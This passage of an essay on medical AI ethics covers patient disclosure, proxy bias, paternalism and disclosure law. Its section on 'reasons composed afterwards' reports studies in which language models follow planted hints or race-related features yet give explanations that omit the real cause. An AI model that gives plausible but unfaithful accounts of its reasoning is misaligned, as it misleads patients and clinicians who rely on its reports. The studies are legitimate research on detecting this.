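Internal grounds may also matter to patients who have no treatment to choose. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of an algorithm that identified patients who needed extra care. According to *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), the algorithm was widely used and systematically underestimated the health needs of Black patients, although race wasn't one of its inputs. It predicted the cost of each patient's care and used that as a proxy for need, but Black patients were sicker at the same level of spending.

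Suppose, to use invented figures again, that each chronic illness leads to $2,000 of care a year for a white patient but only $1,500 for a Black patient, who finds it harder to get appointments. Anyone whose predicted cost is at least $7,500 a year qualifies for a programme of extra help. A white patient therefore qualifies with four illnesses, while a Black patient needs five. The algorithm can be unfair to the Black patient even if it predicts both patients' costs perfectly.

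A Black woman with four illnesses has no options to weigh, because somebody else has decided not to offer her the programme. But she can decide whether to complain, and for that she needs to know that the algorithm ranked people by spending. The inventors of the Dave example point out that this knowledge doesn't settle whether the ranking was wrong, since someone might argue that the programme should go to those who would benefit most rather than to the sickest. They are right, but she can't begin that argument if she thinks the algorithm measured how ill she was.

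Ploug and Holm distinguish explaining a result from letting the patient contest it. A patient may ask about a diagnosis because she wants to know how certain it is, because it surprised her, or because she suspects that something is wrong. She might have heard that some AI systems are racially biased, or wonder who built this one and what they stand to gain. If the doctor tells her that the system uses her tax and credit card records as well as her medical ones, she will have more questions. A patient with such suspicions needs an effective way to challenge the result, which may sometimes mean a second opinion.

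They also concede that an explanation of how the system works will rarely affect a patient's basis for contesting its advice, which helps the argument from irrelevance. She often needs other information, such as how the developers tested the system on different groups of people.

Unfairness can be invisible in a single case. The writers who devised Dave's case imagine a bank whose algorithm turns down Sam, a Black man with a credit score of 680, and gives the reasonable-sounding explanation that his score is below 720. But the bank usually turns down similar white applicants only if they score below 660, and each of them also gets an explanation that sounds reasonable. Sam can't discover this from his own explanation, even if it is accurate, because somebody has to compare the bank's decisions to see the difference.

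An auditor can sometimes do this without seeing inside the system. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes a test of a system that checks patients' medicines. The researchers made three versions of each patient's record, identical except for a line giving the patient's ethnicity as White, Asian or Black, and ran each version through the system three times. Susan could do something similar with Dave's record and see whether the recommendation changes.

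The method would have missed the bias in the spending algorithm, because that algorithm had no racial input to change. To find it, someone had to compare the algorithm's scores with how ill the patients were.

A hospital or insurer that hides an unfair proxy is more likely to be protecting itself from complaints than acting paternalistically. The woman who missed out on the programme is no better off for not knowing. She has lost her chance to object, even though knowing would never have changed her choice of treatment.

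### Caring about how one was judged

The system recommended the treatment that suits Dave, so he may have no complaint about the outcome, but he may still dislike having been sorted by ethnicity.

Muralidharan and colleagues consider the objection that a patient might feel alienated from a recommendation if he knew what it was really based on. They doubt that he would if he could also see good reasons for accepting it. They point out that some people have opposed slavery for bad reasons, and that this doesn't weaken anyone else's opposition to it. They think a patient would be irrational to reject a well-justified treatment merely because a machine had arrived at it by a flawed method.

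The comparison with slavery works for a patient who already has good reasons of his own, but less well for one who is relying on the machine. It also misses part of what Dave might object to. If a man gets the quiet corner table he wanted, then finds out that the restaurant puts everyone of his ethnicity there, he can reasonably resent how he was treated, even though he wouldn't have chosen a different table. Hal has much less reason to mind about badminton, because people have not historically been segregated by the sports they play.

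The people who devised Dave's case also reply that if he changed his priorities on learning that the algorithm had used his ethnicity, the change would be arbitrary, like changing them because of a coin toss. They add that the more likely people are to react irrationally to some information, the more reason there is not to reveal it.

This sounds a lot like the paternalism that the courts rejected. McLellan didn't tell women about the risk of shoulder dystocia because she expected them to choose a caesarean if they knew, and she thought they would be wrong. Susan is doing the same thing if she doesn't tell Dave that the algorithm used his ethnicity because she expects him to refuse palliative care and thinks he would be wrong. She only needs to hide this fact if she thinks it could change his mind, and then the dispute is about whether he would be reasoning badly, which is a judgement about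 Dave rather than about the fact.

The cases differ in that a 9–10% risk is a good reason to think again about a birth, whereas ethnicity may be no reason for Dave to reconsider his treatment. In that respect he resembles the patient who refuses a scan because she hears the word "nuclei". In both cases, an explanation is better than silence. Susan could say, "The system took your ethnic group into account. I think that's because many people in your community feel about food the way you do. Setting the system aside, how would you feel if you couldn't taste anything for months?"

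If Dave asks whether the system used his race, she has even less excuse for avoiding the question. By asking, he has told her that he wants to know, and a false or evasive answer given for his own good would be paternalistic even if his ethnicity had no bearing on the treatment.

### Reasons composed afterwards

The hospital might attach a language model to the system to answer Dave in Susan's place. Suppose its answer is that the recommendation was due to his age and the state of his kidneys. Those might be good reasons for palliative care, but if the system used his ethnicity instead, the explanation isn't faithful, meaning that it doesn't report what drove the output.

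Language models often produce a chain of thought, a written series of steps that appears to lead to the answer. Researchers can test whether it is faithful by planting an influence on the model and checking whether the written steps mention it. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, did this with three commercial models that have since been superseded. They took 100 questions from a medical exam and added a line naming a wrong option as correct.

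| Model | Correct without the hint | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | Almost never |

So a hint could lead a model that answered about nine in ten questions correctly to give a wrong answer most of the time, and two of the three models then gave a medical rationale that left out the main cause of that answer. A patient who writes "I'm sure it's only a migraine" may also be giving a hint, though a weaker one than a line that looks like an answer key.

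Afolabi and colleagues also removed the models' stated reasoning steps one at a time, and only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness, because a doctor with five good reasons for a diagnosis wouldn't abandon it if she lost one.

Other studies have similar findings. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that models trained to reason at length disclosed their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) looked at 12 models that write out their reasoning separately from the answer the user sees. The reasoning and the visible answer diverged in 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where a misleading hint had led a model to the wrong answer. Rates for individual models ranged from 19.6% to 94.7%, which suggests that a hospital's choice of model matters.

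These tests may exaggerate the problem somewhat. *Lie to Me* (2026), which also tested 12 models, warns that it counts an explanation as faithful only if the explanation mentions the hint explicitly, so it can miss indirect acknowledgements. Exam questions with planted hints are also very different from a consultation about cancer.

In the experiment closest to Dave's case, Ahsan and Wallace (2025, *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. In two small language models, they found a feature that responded to mentions of Black patients and to words such as "cocaine" and "incarceration". They strengthened this feature while the models read 500 hospital summaries and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers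 rose by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other. Strengthening a feature for white patients instead hardly changed the share in the first model and raised it by 9 points in the second.

None of the models' explanations for these answers mentioned race, and one cited the patient's stress and medication instead. So a model can give plausible medical reasons for an answer that its race feature has changed. These figures don't show how often race affects real recommendations, because artificially strengthening a feature is a much bigger intervention than typing a patient's ethnicity into a record.

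Outside medicine, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on hiring, loans and university admissions. It found that gender, race, religion and ethnicity affected decisions without appearing among the models' stated reasons.

A patient can't assume that a correct answer comes with a true account of how the AI reached it, either. On 150 medical exam questions, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that correct answers often had less faithful explanations than incorrect answers did. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that make a mistake in their written steps but still reach the right answer, because they correct the mistake without writing the correction down.

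Composed reasons can still be useful, as those from the hypothetical Justifiable AI would be to Alice. But they mislead when someone presents them as the system's own. Dave would then believe that his ethnicity had played no part, so he would have no reason to ask about it. Lim and colleagues compare a model that justifies every recommendation to a skilled rhetorician whom a doctor hires to defend all her decisions. Once you know he can make a convincing case for anything, his arguments shouldn't make you trust her more.

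Honest labelling would remove the deception, though not the rhetoric. The screen could say, "Here are some reasons for this treatment. We don't know whether the system used them." If Susan knows that the system used Dave's ethnicity but reads out only the part about his kidneys to spare his feelings, she misleads him for his own good. That is paternalistic even if the truth is irrelevant to his treatment. If she believes what is on the screen, she isn't being paternalistic, but Dave is just as misinformed.

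### Choosing a system that nobody can read

So far, Susan has known that the algorithm used Dave's ethnicity. With many systems, nobody can read the reasoning, so she wouldn't know this and couldn't withhold it. But hospitals choose their systems, and if a hospital could have bought a readable one, its choice is the reason its doctors have nothing to tell patients.

McLellan made a similar choice when she decided against another scan because the scans made Montgomery anxious. If a hospital picks an opaque system because a readable one might upset patients, its choice is paternalistic in the same way, even though no doctor there hides a fact. If it picks the system because patients can't contest reasoning they can't see, the choice is self-serving.

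Most hospitals will have a better reason for using an opaque system, which is that it's more accurate. Alex London compared opaque algorithms to drugs like lithium, and called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless it benefits patients enough to make up for the lost accuracy. If the opaque system saves more lives, the hospital isn't bypassing anyone's judgement by using it.

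In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue that a more accurate system doesn't always lead to better health, because the result also depends on what doctors do with its advice. If doctors ignore a system they can't understand, patients don't benefit from its accuracy, and the accusation of lethal prejudice could then apply to preferring the opaque system instead.

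Suppose doctors make 100 mistakes, of which an opaque system would catch 80 and a readable one 60. If doctors accept half of the opaque system's corrections, it prevents 40 mistakes. If they accept 80% of the readable system's corrections, it prevents 48. But if they accepted the opaque system's corrections just as often, it would prevent 64. To choose between the systems, a hospital needs to know how often doctors will accept each system's corrections, which it could find out with a trial.

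People may also say that nobody can read a system when nobody has checked. Ahsan and Wallace could partly read two language models, and the NHS researchers could test for the influence of ethnicity without reading the model at all. Hatherley and colleagues warn that programs which explain a black box only approximate it, so their explanations may be incomplete or misleading. Still, a hospital that could have checked whether its system treats ethnic groups differently, and didn't, has a poor excuse for not knowing. The courts in Whitaker's and Montgomery's cases asked both what the doctor knew about the patient's concerns and what the doctor should have known. It seems reasonable to hold hospitals to a similar standard for their software.

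### What doctors need to know

Susan may need to know that the algorithm used Dave's ethnicity, even if Dave doesn't. Lim and colleagues defend transparency mainly for the sake of doctors. In one of their cases, a doctor favours one treatment and a transparent system recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates, learns that people of that ethnicity have a genetic tendency towards a disease she had overlooked, and changes her mind. If she had instead found that the system had made a rare mistake, she could have kept to her original plan.

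If the system had been opaque, she would have had to choose, like Alice's doctor, between ignoring advice that is usually better than her own and acting against her own judgement without knowing what is wrong with it.

Knowing the grounds for a system's advice can help even when the advice matches the clinician's own judgement. In another of their examples, a nurse has a gut feeling that a patient with breathing difficulties is having a cardiac arrest, but can't say why. The system gives the same diagnosis and identifies a particular breathing pattern as the reason, which the nurse can then look for in other patients.

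This only works if the grounds make sense to somebody. Lim and colleagues imagine opening a black box and finding that it recommends palliative care because of the patient's yoghurt consumption, the number of plants in the hospital and the climate where he spent his first ten years. Training would not help a doctor much with grounds like these. They reply that some readable systems already work well, including one that predicts risk for emergency patients. They also accept that in an emergency, a doctor may have no time to think about grounds.

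They think transparency gives hospitals one reason to prefer a system, to be weighed against others such as accuracy, but they don't claim that doctors have a right to know a system's reasons. Their argument supports a stronger claim for a patient who relies on her doctor to check the advice. The woman with pneumonia and asthma can't be expected to know how a model learned from hospital records, but she can expect somebody competent to have looked at why it recommends sending her home, where that is possible.

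This suggests that the doctor should examine the grounds for the advice and tell the patient about those that might matter to him. That works well for things like blood counts, where the doctor knows more, but less well for anything that stands in for the patient's own wishes. Susan can find out whether Dave's ethnic group has a higher risk of side effects, but she needs Dave to tell her how he feels about food.

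Transparency for doctors also creates a new opportunity for paternalism. Susan had nothing to hide from Dave while the system was opaque, but once she can see that it used his ethnicity, she has to decide whether to tell him, and she may be tempted to protect him by saying nothing. She could leave it out innocently if she has checked that palliative care fits his values, has no reason to think he would care, and would tell him if he asked. Those conditions are probably enough for badminton, but so many patients would care about the use of their ethnicity that she should usually mention it.

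| Type of ground | Relevant to choosing a treatment? | Relevant to contesting the decision? | Would silence be paternalistic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A medical fact that is itself a reason, such as a low chance that chemotherapy will work | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the doctor hides it for the patient's good |
| A harmless proxy that fits the patient, such as Hal's badminton | Only if he relies on the system's authority | Rarely | No, unless she hides it so that he won't refuse the treatment |
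| A sensitive proxy that fits the patient, such as Dave's ethnicity | Only if he relies on the system's authority | Yes, if he objects to how he was judged | Yes, if she hides it to spare his feelings or steer his choice |
| A proxy that doesn't fit the patient, such as Dan's ethnicity | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she suspects the mismatch and hides it for his good |
| A mistake learned from the data, such as asthma lowering the risk from pneumonia | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she knows and wants to avoid worrying the patient; otherwise it is usually careless |
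| An unfair proxy, such as spending used in place of medical need | Rarely | Yes | Usually self-serving instead |
| A pattern that means nothing to anyone, such as a texture in a few pixels | No | Rarely | No |
| A ground that nobody can read | Nobody can tell | Nobody can tell, though tests on different groups may help | No, unless someone chose the system to keep patients from knowing, for their own good |

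## The patient who is not told that AI was used

Susan had to decide how much to tell Dave about the reasons behind an algorithm's advice. Many patients never learn that an algorithm was used in their care.

Suppose Ruth has a routine mammogram. A program marks a faint spot on the image and scores it as probably harmless. A radiologist looks at the spot, agrees, and writes to tell Ruth that her result is normal. The letter doesn't mention the program, and it has never occurred to Ruth that there might be one.

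Most ethicists who have written about such cases think the radiologist should tell her. Hatherley (2024) disagrees. In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning systems to patients?*, he rejects four arguments for a duty to disclose, based on risk, rights, materiality and autonomy. He asks only whether it is wrong for a doctor to say nothing, so it could still be better to tell the patient. He also limits his claim to software that advises a clinician and no longer learns from new data once it is in use, like the software in Ruth's case.

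### Risk

Doctors warn patients about the risks of a treatment, and software has risks too. A program that did well in testing may do badly on another hospital's images, or on women from ethnic groups that were rare in its training data. Someone could tamper with an image to make the program misread it. The radiologist may not notice a mistake, because she can't see how the program works and may check its results less carefully once she is used to it.

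Hatherley thinks the danger of tampering is exaggerated, since the main threat is insurance fraud and simple detectors are good at spotting altered images. He takes the other risks more seriously but argues that Ruth is the wrong person to deal with them. If the program is unreliable, the hospital should fix it, give it a very small role or stop using it. Asking Ruth to accept the risk lets the hospital and the developer avoid responsibility when something goes wrong. He adds that doctors have biases too, which nobody requires them to disclose.

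The point about responsibility is good, and Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* also makes it. But it works only if hospitals can tell which programs are unreliable. Stanford Law School's *Consent All the Way Down* cites a 2025 survey in which only 8% of healthcare organisations were very confident that they could identify emerging AI risks.

Hatherley also suggests that experts' reluctance to accept advice from algorithms may protect patients from biased software. But this protection is unreliable in mammography. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, describes a study in which incorrect AI suggestions made radiologists more likely to misread mammograms, regardless of experience.

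Suppose that out of 1,000 women with breast cancer, a radiologist working alone finds the cancer in 850. With the program, she finds 50 she would have missed but dismisses 20 she would have found, because the program scored them as harmless, so she finds 880 in total. Ruth does better with the program on average, so this risk gives her no reason to refuse it. But if Ruth belongs to a group for which the 50 and the 20 are reversed, the radiologist finds only 820, and Ruth has an excellent reason to refuse.

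In that case, she needs to know the program's record with women like her. A line in the letter saying "we use AI" wouldn't give her that information, and a hospital that knew the record shouldn't use the program on her anyway. The risk argument is more convincing when nobody knows the record yet. The legal scholar Glenn Cohen, quoted in Bioethics Today, thinks the legal duty to disclose is likely to be strongest when the doctor lacks good grounds for believing that the AI's recommendation is correct.

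### A right to refuse

Ruth can't refuse something she doesn't know about. Ploug and Holm, who also defended patients' ability to contest AI diagnoses, argued in 2020 that patients have a right to refuse AI in diagnosis and treatment planning. Hatherley reports that they base this right on a right to act on rational concerns about the future. For example, a patient might fear that a few companies will monopolise diagnosis or that AI will take control of important institutions.

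Hatherley objects that such a right would cover far too much. Patients have no right to refuse managed care, for example, even though people have long had rational concerns about it. Under this American system, insurers control costs partly by limiting which doctors and treatments they pay for. He also points out that once manufacturers build machine learning into X-ray and MRI machines, hospitals would have to run two sets of equipment to respect everyone's choice.

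How hard it is to offer Ruth an alternative depends on what the program does. If it marks images after the machine has produced them, the radiologist can switch it off and read Ruth's images without it. If it helps form the images, the clinic might need another machine. Radiologists disagree about whether patients should be told. In *From resistance to reliance*, a study of 18 radiologists, ten said that patients should be informed and able to consent. Five saw no need to tell them as long as a radiologist reviewed the results, and compared AI to the image processing that patients aren't told about either.

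*Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* offers a narrower and better basis for refusal. It accepts that patients have a weaker claim over the tools a clinician reasons with than over their own bodies and health information. But a patient may object because her data would go to an outside company, because institutions have discriminated against her before, or because nobody has tested the model on people like her. These concerns are about her own care, so they don't give her a veto over every trend in medicine that worries her. Because of them, the clinic should tell Ruth where her images go, which may matter more to her than whether a program marked a spot on one of them.

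### Material facts and unpopular ones

Jessica Findley and colleagues, whose argument Hatherley discusses, hold that a fact is probably material if a substantial number of patients would change their minds about consenting once they learned it. Many people distrust AI, so its use might be material by this standard.

Hatherley has four objections. First, doctors don't list everything that shapes their advice, such as a half-remembered lecture or how their last 30 patients did, and he regards a program like Ruth's as another such influence. Second, he denies that patients' reactions can settle what doctors must disclose. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse treatment if they learned that their doctor was gay, but the doctor wouldn't be obliged to tell them. Third, he says that researchers had found distrust of algorithms but not of the doctors who use them. Finally, he thinks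 this distrust is irrational, so a reasonable patient wouldn't share it.

Two experiments published in 2025 provide the evidence that he said was missing. For *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde showed 1,276 American adults an advertisement for a family doctor. Some versions said the doctor used AI, and one didn't mention AI. For *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, Chen and Cui gave 1,762 American adults a description of a doctor with average experience and varied what it said about "AI, such as ChatGPT".

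| What participants read | Willingness to make an appointment, from 1 to 5 (Reis and colleagues) | Intention to seek the doctor's help, from 0 to 1 (Chen and Cui) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 3.61 | 0.50 |
| The doctor doesn't use AI | – | 0.63 |
| Uses AI for administration | 3.32 | – |
| Uses AI for diagnosis | 3.16 | – |
| Uses AI for treatment | 3.15 | – |
| Uses AI moderately | – | 0.34 |
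| Uses AI extensively | – | 0.30 |

In the first experiment, saying that the doctor used AI for diagnosis lowered willingness by 11% of the scale, compared with not mentioning AI. In the second, moderate use of AI lowered intention by 16% of the scale. The reference to ChatGPT may explain some of the difference, since people might worry less about software designed to read scans. Both experiments used imaginary doctors, and neither shows that anyone would refuse a real mammogram.

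The results also support Hatherley's point about patients' reactions. Reis and colleagues found that people thought a doctor less competent even if he used AI only for administration, which has little to do with medical skill. If a clinic had to disclose everything that lowered patients' opinion of it, it would have to tell them that a program schedules their appointments.

His comparison with half-remembered lectures is less convincing. A lecture shapes how a radiologist reads thousands of images, while the program assesses Ruth's image in particular. Its result is more like a note from a colleague who has looked at the image. Patients aren't usually told about such notes either, though they could reasonably ask who the colleague was and how good he is.

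Distrust of medical AI is sometimes rational. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (Mello, Char and Xu, 2025) cites a survey in which only a third of American adults trusted healthcare systems to use AI responsibly. Someone who knows nothing about a program's record and doubts that the hospital has checked it has some reason to be cautious. If the radiologist knows the record is good, she can tell her patient, who may then stop worrying.

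### Wanting to know

Patients seem to want to be told. In another survey that Mello, Char and Xu cite, 63% of American adults said it was very true that they would want to be notified about the use of AI in their care. According to Psychiatric News (2024), Platt and colleagues found that people wanted to be notified about AI more, on average, than respondents to an earlier survey wanted to be notified about the use of their health information or tissue samples. Platt and colleagues concluded that health systems should ask when and how to notify patients, rather than whether to.

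The survey closest to Ruth's case comes from a hospital in Dallas. For *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms* (2025), Ozcan, Dogan and colleagues offered a questionnaire to women who came for screening between February and August 2023. Of the 518 who answered, 74.1% thought the clinic needed a patient's consent before using AI to interpret her mammogram. Only 4.4% were comfortable with AI reading it alone, but 71.0% preferred AI to act as a second reader alongside a radiologist. (Only 15% of the women who were screened took part, so the true percentages could be quite different.)

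Since 74.1% and 71.0% add up to 145.1%, at least 45% of the women gave both answers. They wanted the clinic to ask permission for something they already favoured, so asking wouldn't have changed their choice. The program's involvement therefore isn't relevant to them in the strict sense, even though they wanted to hear about it. If Ruth is one of them, she would have the mammogram and accept the result whether or not the letter mentioned AI.

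Her wish may matter for other reasons. Silence can mislead her if she assumes that only people read mammograms. Frank Ursin and co-authors, whom Hatherley quotes, say that failing to disclose the use of AI "may amount to a form of deceit". Whether it deceives patients depends on what they expect, which is changing. The participants in Chen and Cui's experiment liked the doctor much better when the description ruled out AI than when it didn't mention AI, perhaps because some already suspected that he used it. Once most women assume that a program analyzes their mammograms, a letter that doesn't mention it will hardly deceive them.

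For some patients, the use of AI is also relevant in the strict sense. Hatherley considers only what a reasonable patient would find significant, but under the legal test from Whitaker's and Montgomery's cases, a risk is also material if the doctor should know that this particular patient would care about it. If Ruth has told the clinic that a computer once misread her sister's scan, the radiologist can't assume that she is indifferent to the program. Knowing that it was used could affect how far she trusts the advice, as knowing Golde's plans for his cells could have affected Moore's trust in Golde's advice.

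A widespread wish to know can also justify a law. Voters may reasonably require clinics to disclose their use of AI to patients, just as they may require restaurants to display calories, even if a clinic that kept quiet before the law did nothing wrong.

### Autonomy

Software can contain value judgements, as Watson for Oncology did when it ranked treatments by survival. Hatherley gives the example of DreaMed Advisor Pro, which recommends insulin doses that keep blood sugar under tight control, though some diabetic patients would accept higher blood sugar to reduce the risk of it falling too low. A program that reads mammograms has a similar setting for how suspicious a spot must look before the program flags it.

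Suppose that 60 of every 10,000 women screened have cancer. At a sensitive setting, the clinic calls back 1,000 women for more tests and finds 54 of the cancers. At a stricter setting, it calls back 500 and finds 48. The sensitive setting finds six more cancers but causes 494 more false alarms, or about 82 for each extra cancer. A woman should want the sensitive setting if she thinks a missed cancer is more than 82 times as bad as a false alarm, but whoever chose the setting has made that judgement for her.

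Hatherley replies that textbooks contain value judgements too, and that radiologists differ in how readily they call women back. Both points are true, and they suggest that Ruth would learn more from the clinic's rates of false alarms and missed cancers than from knowing whether a person or a program applied the threshold. He also argues that a system which only assists the doctor doesn't threaten shared decisions, as long as the doctor knows what values it contains and discusses the options with the patient. But Ruth's radiologist may not know how the developers chose the threshold, and a normal result doesn't usually lead to a discussion.

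The autonomy argument also relies on the opacity of AI. If Ruth asks why the program rated the spot as harmless, the radiologist may be unable to say. Hatherley doubts that this will happen often, and points out that disclosure wouldn't help when it does, because the radiologist still couldn't explain the score after telling Ruth that she had used AI.

*Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* says that a patient who knows AI contributed to her scan is better able to ask informed questions, seek a second opinion and report errors. Ruth could ask, "What did you think of the spot before you saw the score?" The radiologist can answer that without understanding the program, and if she realises she hadn't formed a view, she may look again. This practical benefit is modest, since few women with a normal result will ring the clinic to ask.

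Hatherley is probably right that the radiologist doesn't always wrong a patient by not mentioning a well-tested program. His arguments are weaker when the patient is known to object to AI, when the program's record is uncertain, or when the program has more influence than the radiologist admits.

### When the patient asks

None of this would justify a misleading answer. Suppose Ruth rings the clinic and asks, "Did a computer look at my scan?" The radiologist might reply, "I read every image myself." This is true, but it is meant to make Ruth believe that no computer did. If the radiologist says it to spare her worry, it is as paternalistic as an evasive answer to Dave about his ethnicity would be.

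The radiologist could say, "Yes, a program marks anything that looks suspicious, but I look at the whole image and decide." If Ruth then asks how often the program is wrong and the radiologist doesn't know, she should say so and offer to find out. So doctors need to know a few facts about their software even if they don't volunteer them.

Hospitals can also make it easier to ask about AI. A notice in the waiting room could say that the clinic uses AI to help read mammograms and name someone who can answer questions. Women who don't care would lose a few seconds reading it. But if nobody reads the notice, the hospital could still easily use it to claim that patients knew.

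### Keeping quiet so that patients accept good care

In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a focus group study, doctors worried that disclosure could overwhelm patients and add to their own administrative work. Both worries are reasons not to tell patients that AI was used, though only the first is about the patients themselves. Amann, Vayena and colleagues (2023) interviewed stroke patients, relatives and clinicians in Germany and Switzerland for *Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence*. Some interviewees also feared that telling patients would confuse them or erode their trust.

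A radiologist who reads 80 mammograms a day and has no time to discuss the software with every woman isn't being paternalistic. But a clinic is being paternalistic if it keeps quiet because it expects some women to refuse the software and thinks they would be wrong to. McLellan had the same kind of reason for not mentioning shoulder dystocia, and a clinic that keeps quiet for this reason can't also claim that the use of AI doesn't matter to patients.

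The clinic does have a better argument than McLellan had. The risk she hid was a good reason to consider a caesarean, whereas women who refuse a program that finds more cancers may be acting on a prejudice. Disclosure could also do harm. According to a Stanford Law School post, Mello and colleagues cite evidence that patients find messages drafted by AI more empathetic than those written by doctors, but rate the same messages much lower once they learn that AI was involved. According to the post, disclosure can make some patients worse off, but findings about messages and mammograms don't justify keeping quiet about other tools.

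The harm from disclosure depends on what the clinic offers women who object to AI. Suppose it screens 100,000 women, finds 6 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5 without it, and 2% of the women object. If those 2,000 women skip screening, the clinic misses 12 cancers that it would have found with AI. If a radiologist reads their images without AI, it misses two. Since the clinic can prevent most of the harm by offering this alternative, the risk of refusals gives it little excuse for deceiving the 98,000 women who don't object.

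The doctor can also tell patients why she uses the program, as Reis and colleagues recommend. "It helps me find about one more cancer in every thousand women" might reassure someone who would be alarmed by "AI was used". A clinic could test whether it does by trying both sentences with its own patients before deciding that they can't cope with being told.

### When no clinician checks

Hatherley's argument doesn't cover systems that replace the clinician. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, describe tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software can classify a patient's chest X-ray without a radiologist or clinical officer reviewing the result. They say patients don't learn that AI has read their X-ray or how often the software is wrong, and have no formal way to ask for a human to check the result.

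Clinics have good reason to use such software because radiologists are scarce and many patients might otherwise get no reading at all. A patient who is told about the software may therefore have no better option that day. But if it misses his tuberculosis, he could go home and infect his family. If he knew that no clinician had looked at his X-ray and that the software misses some cases, he would have more reason to come back when his cough didn't improve. This information is therefore relevant to a decision he can still make, and the clinic could give it to him in two sentences.

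### What the law requires

American consent law gives Ruth little help. Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) quotes Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, who says that courts have decided few cases and that, under current doctrine, doctors may usually have no duty to tell patients about AI. Newer, more specific statutes may require a doctor or hospital to disclose that AI was used, what role it played, or the grounds for its output.

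In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to learn that such a decision is automated and to receive meaningful information about the logic involved, which comes closest to a right to know the grounds for a decision. But Ruth's radiologist made the final decision, so these rules probably don't apply. Ankolekar calls this a paradox, because the human oversight meant to protect patients may also weaken their claim to an explanation.

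But a doctor's signature may not always be enough to avoid Article 22. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score to decide whether to grant a loan. A patient could try the same argument against a doctor who accepts every score without looking at the scan.

The EU's AI Act adds several duties, most of which wouldn't help Ruth:

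- Article 13 requires developers of high-risk systems to give hospitals information about accuracy, limitations and how to interpret the output. It doesn't require anyone to pass this on to patients.
- Article 50(1) requires developers to make sure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* notes that it has applied since 2 August 2026. It covers a chatbot that answers Ruth's questions but not a program that only the radiologist sees.
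- Article 86 entitles people to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision, if it significantly affects them in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Ankolekar treats the right to an explanation as covering high-risk systems in general, including much medical software. But Article 86 applies only to systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include those that sort emergency patients by urgency or help public authorities decide who is eligible for healthcare services. Software regulated as a medical device usually counts as high-risk under a different provision, so Article 86 doesn't apply to it unless it also has one of the listed uses. If a public health service excluded a patient from extra care because of a spending algorithm, that patient might therefore have a right to an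 explanation that Ruth lacks.

An amending law, the Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for systems listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, on 2 August 2028. Article 13 therefore doesn't yet bind the maker of Ruth's program. Article 86 is probably of little use before December 2027 either, because it depends on the classification of the Annex III systems.

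Some countries and states require disclosure by law. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, Article 7 of Italy's Law 132/2025 requires it whenever AI is used in a patient's care. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires clinics to label messages that generative AI writes about a patient's clinical information and to explain how to reach a human. Messages that a licensed or certified healthcare provider has read and reviewed are exempt.

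That exemption assumes that the reviewer will catch mistakes, which is doubtful if she approves 60 drafts in a morning. The exemption makes more sense if the law is meant to tell patients whether a person takes responsibility for the message. Either way, AB 3030 wouldn't cover a program that scores X-rays.

Two Texas laws require disclosure. SB 1188, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and to review the records the AI creates. HB 149, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose AI used in relation to a health service or treatment by the day the service or treatment begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. But HB 149 refers to a rule about systems that interact with consumers, so it is less clear whether the law covers tools that patients never see.

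| Rule | What it requires | Would it cover Ruth's mammogram? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | Use, and the logic behind the decision | Probably not, because a radiologist decided |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Information for the hospital, not the patient | From August 2028, but Ruth wouldn't receive it |
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Use | No, because she doesn't interact with the program |
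| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably not |
| Italy, Law 132/2025 | Use | Yes |
| California, AB 3030 | Use, in messages that no clinician has reviewed | No |
| Texas, SB 1188 | Use, in diagnosis | Yes |

Of the women surveyed in Dallas in 2023, 74% thought the clinic needed their consent to use AI. A Texas law, SB 1188, now requires radiologists to tell patients if they use AI for diagnosis. It doesn't require them to ask permission or to say how often the program is wrong.

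## What happens when people are shown an AI's explanation

If Ruth learns that a program scored her mammogram, she may want to know why it called the spot harmless. In an experiment with pictures of skin conditions, written reasons made people without medical training more likely to follow the AI, even when it was wrong. This casts doubt on an assumption behind the case for answering her, that reasons help people judge advice.

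### The skin-lesion experiment

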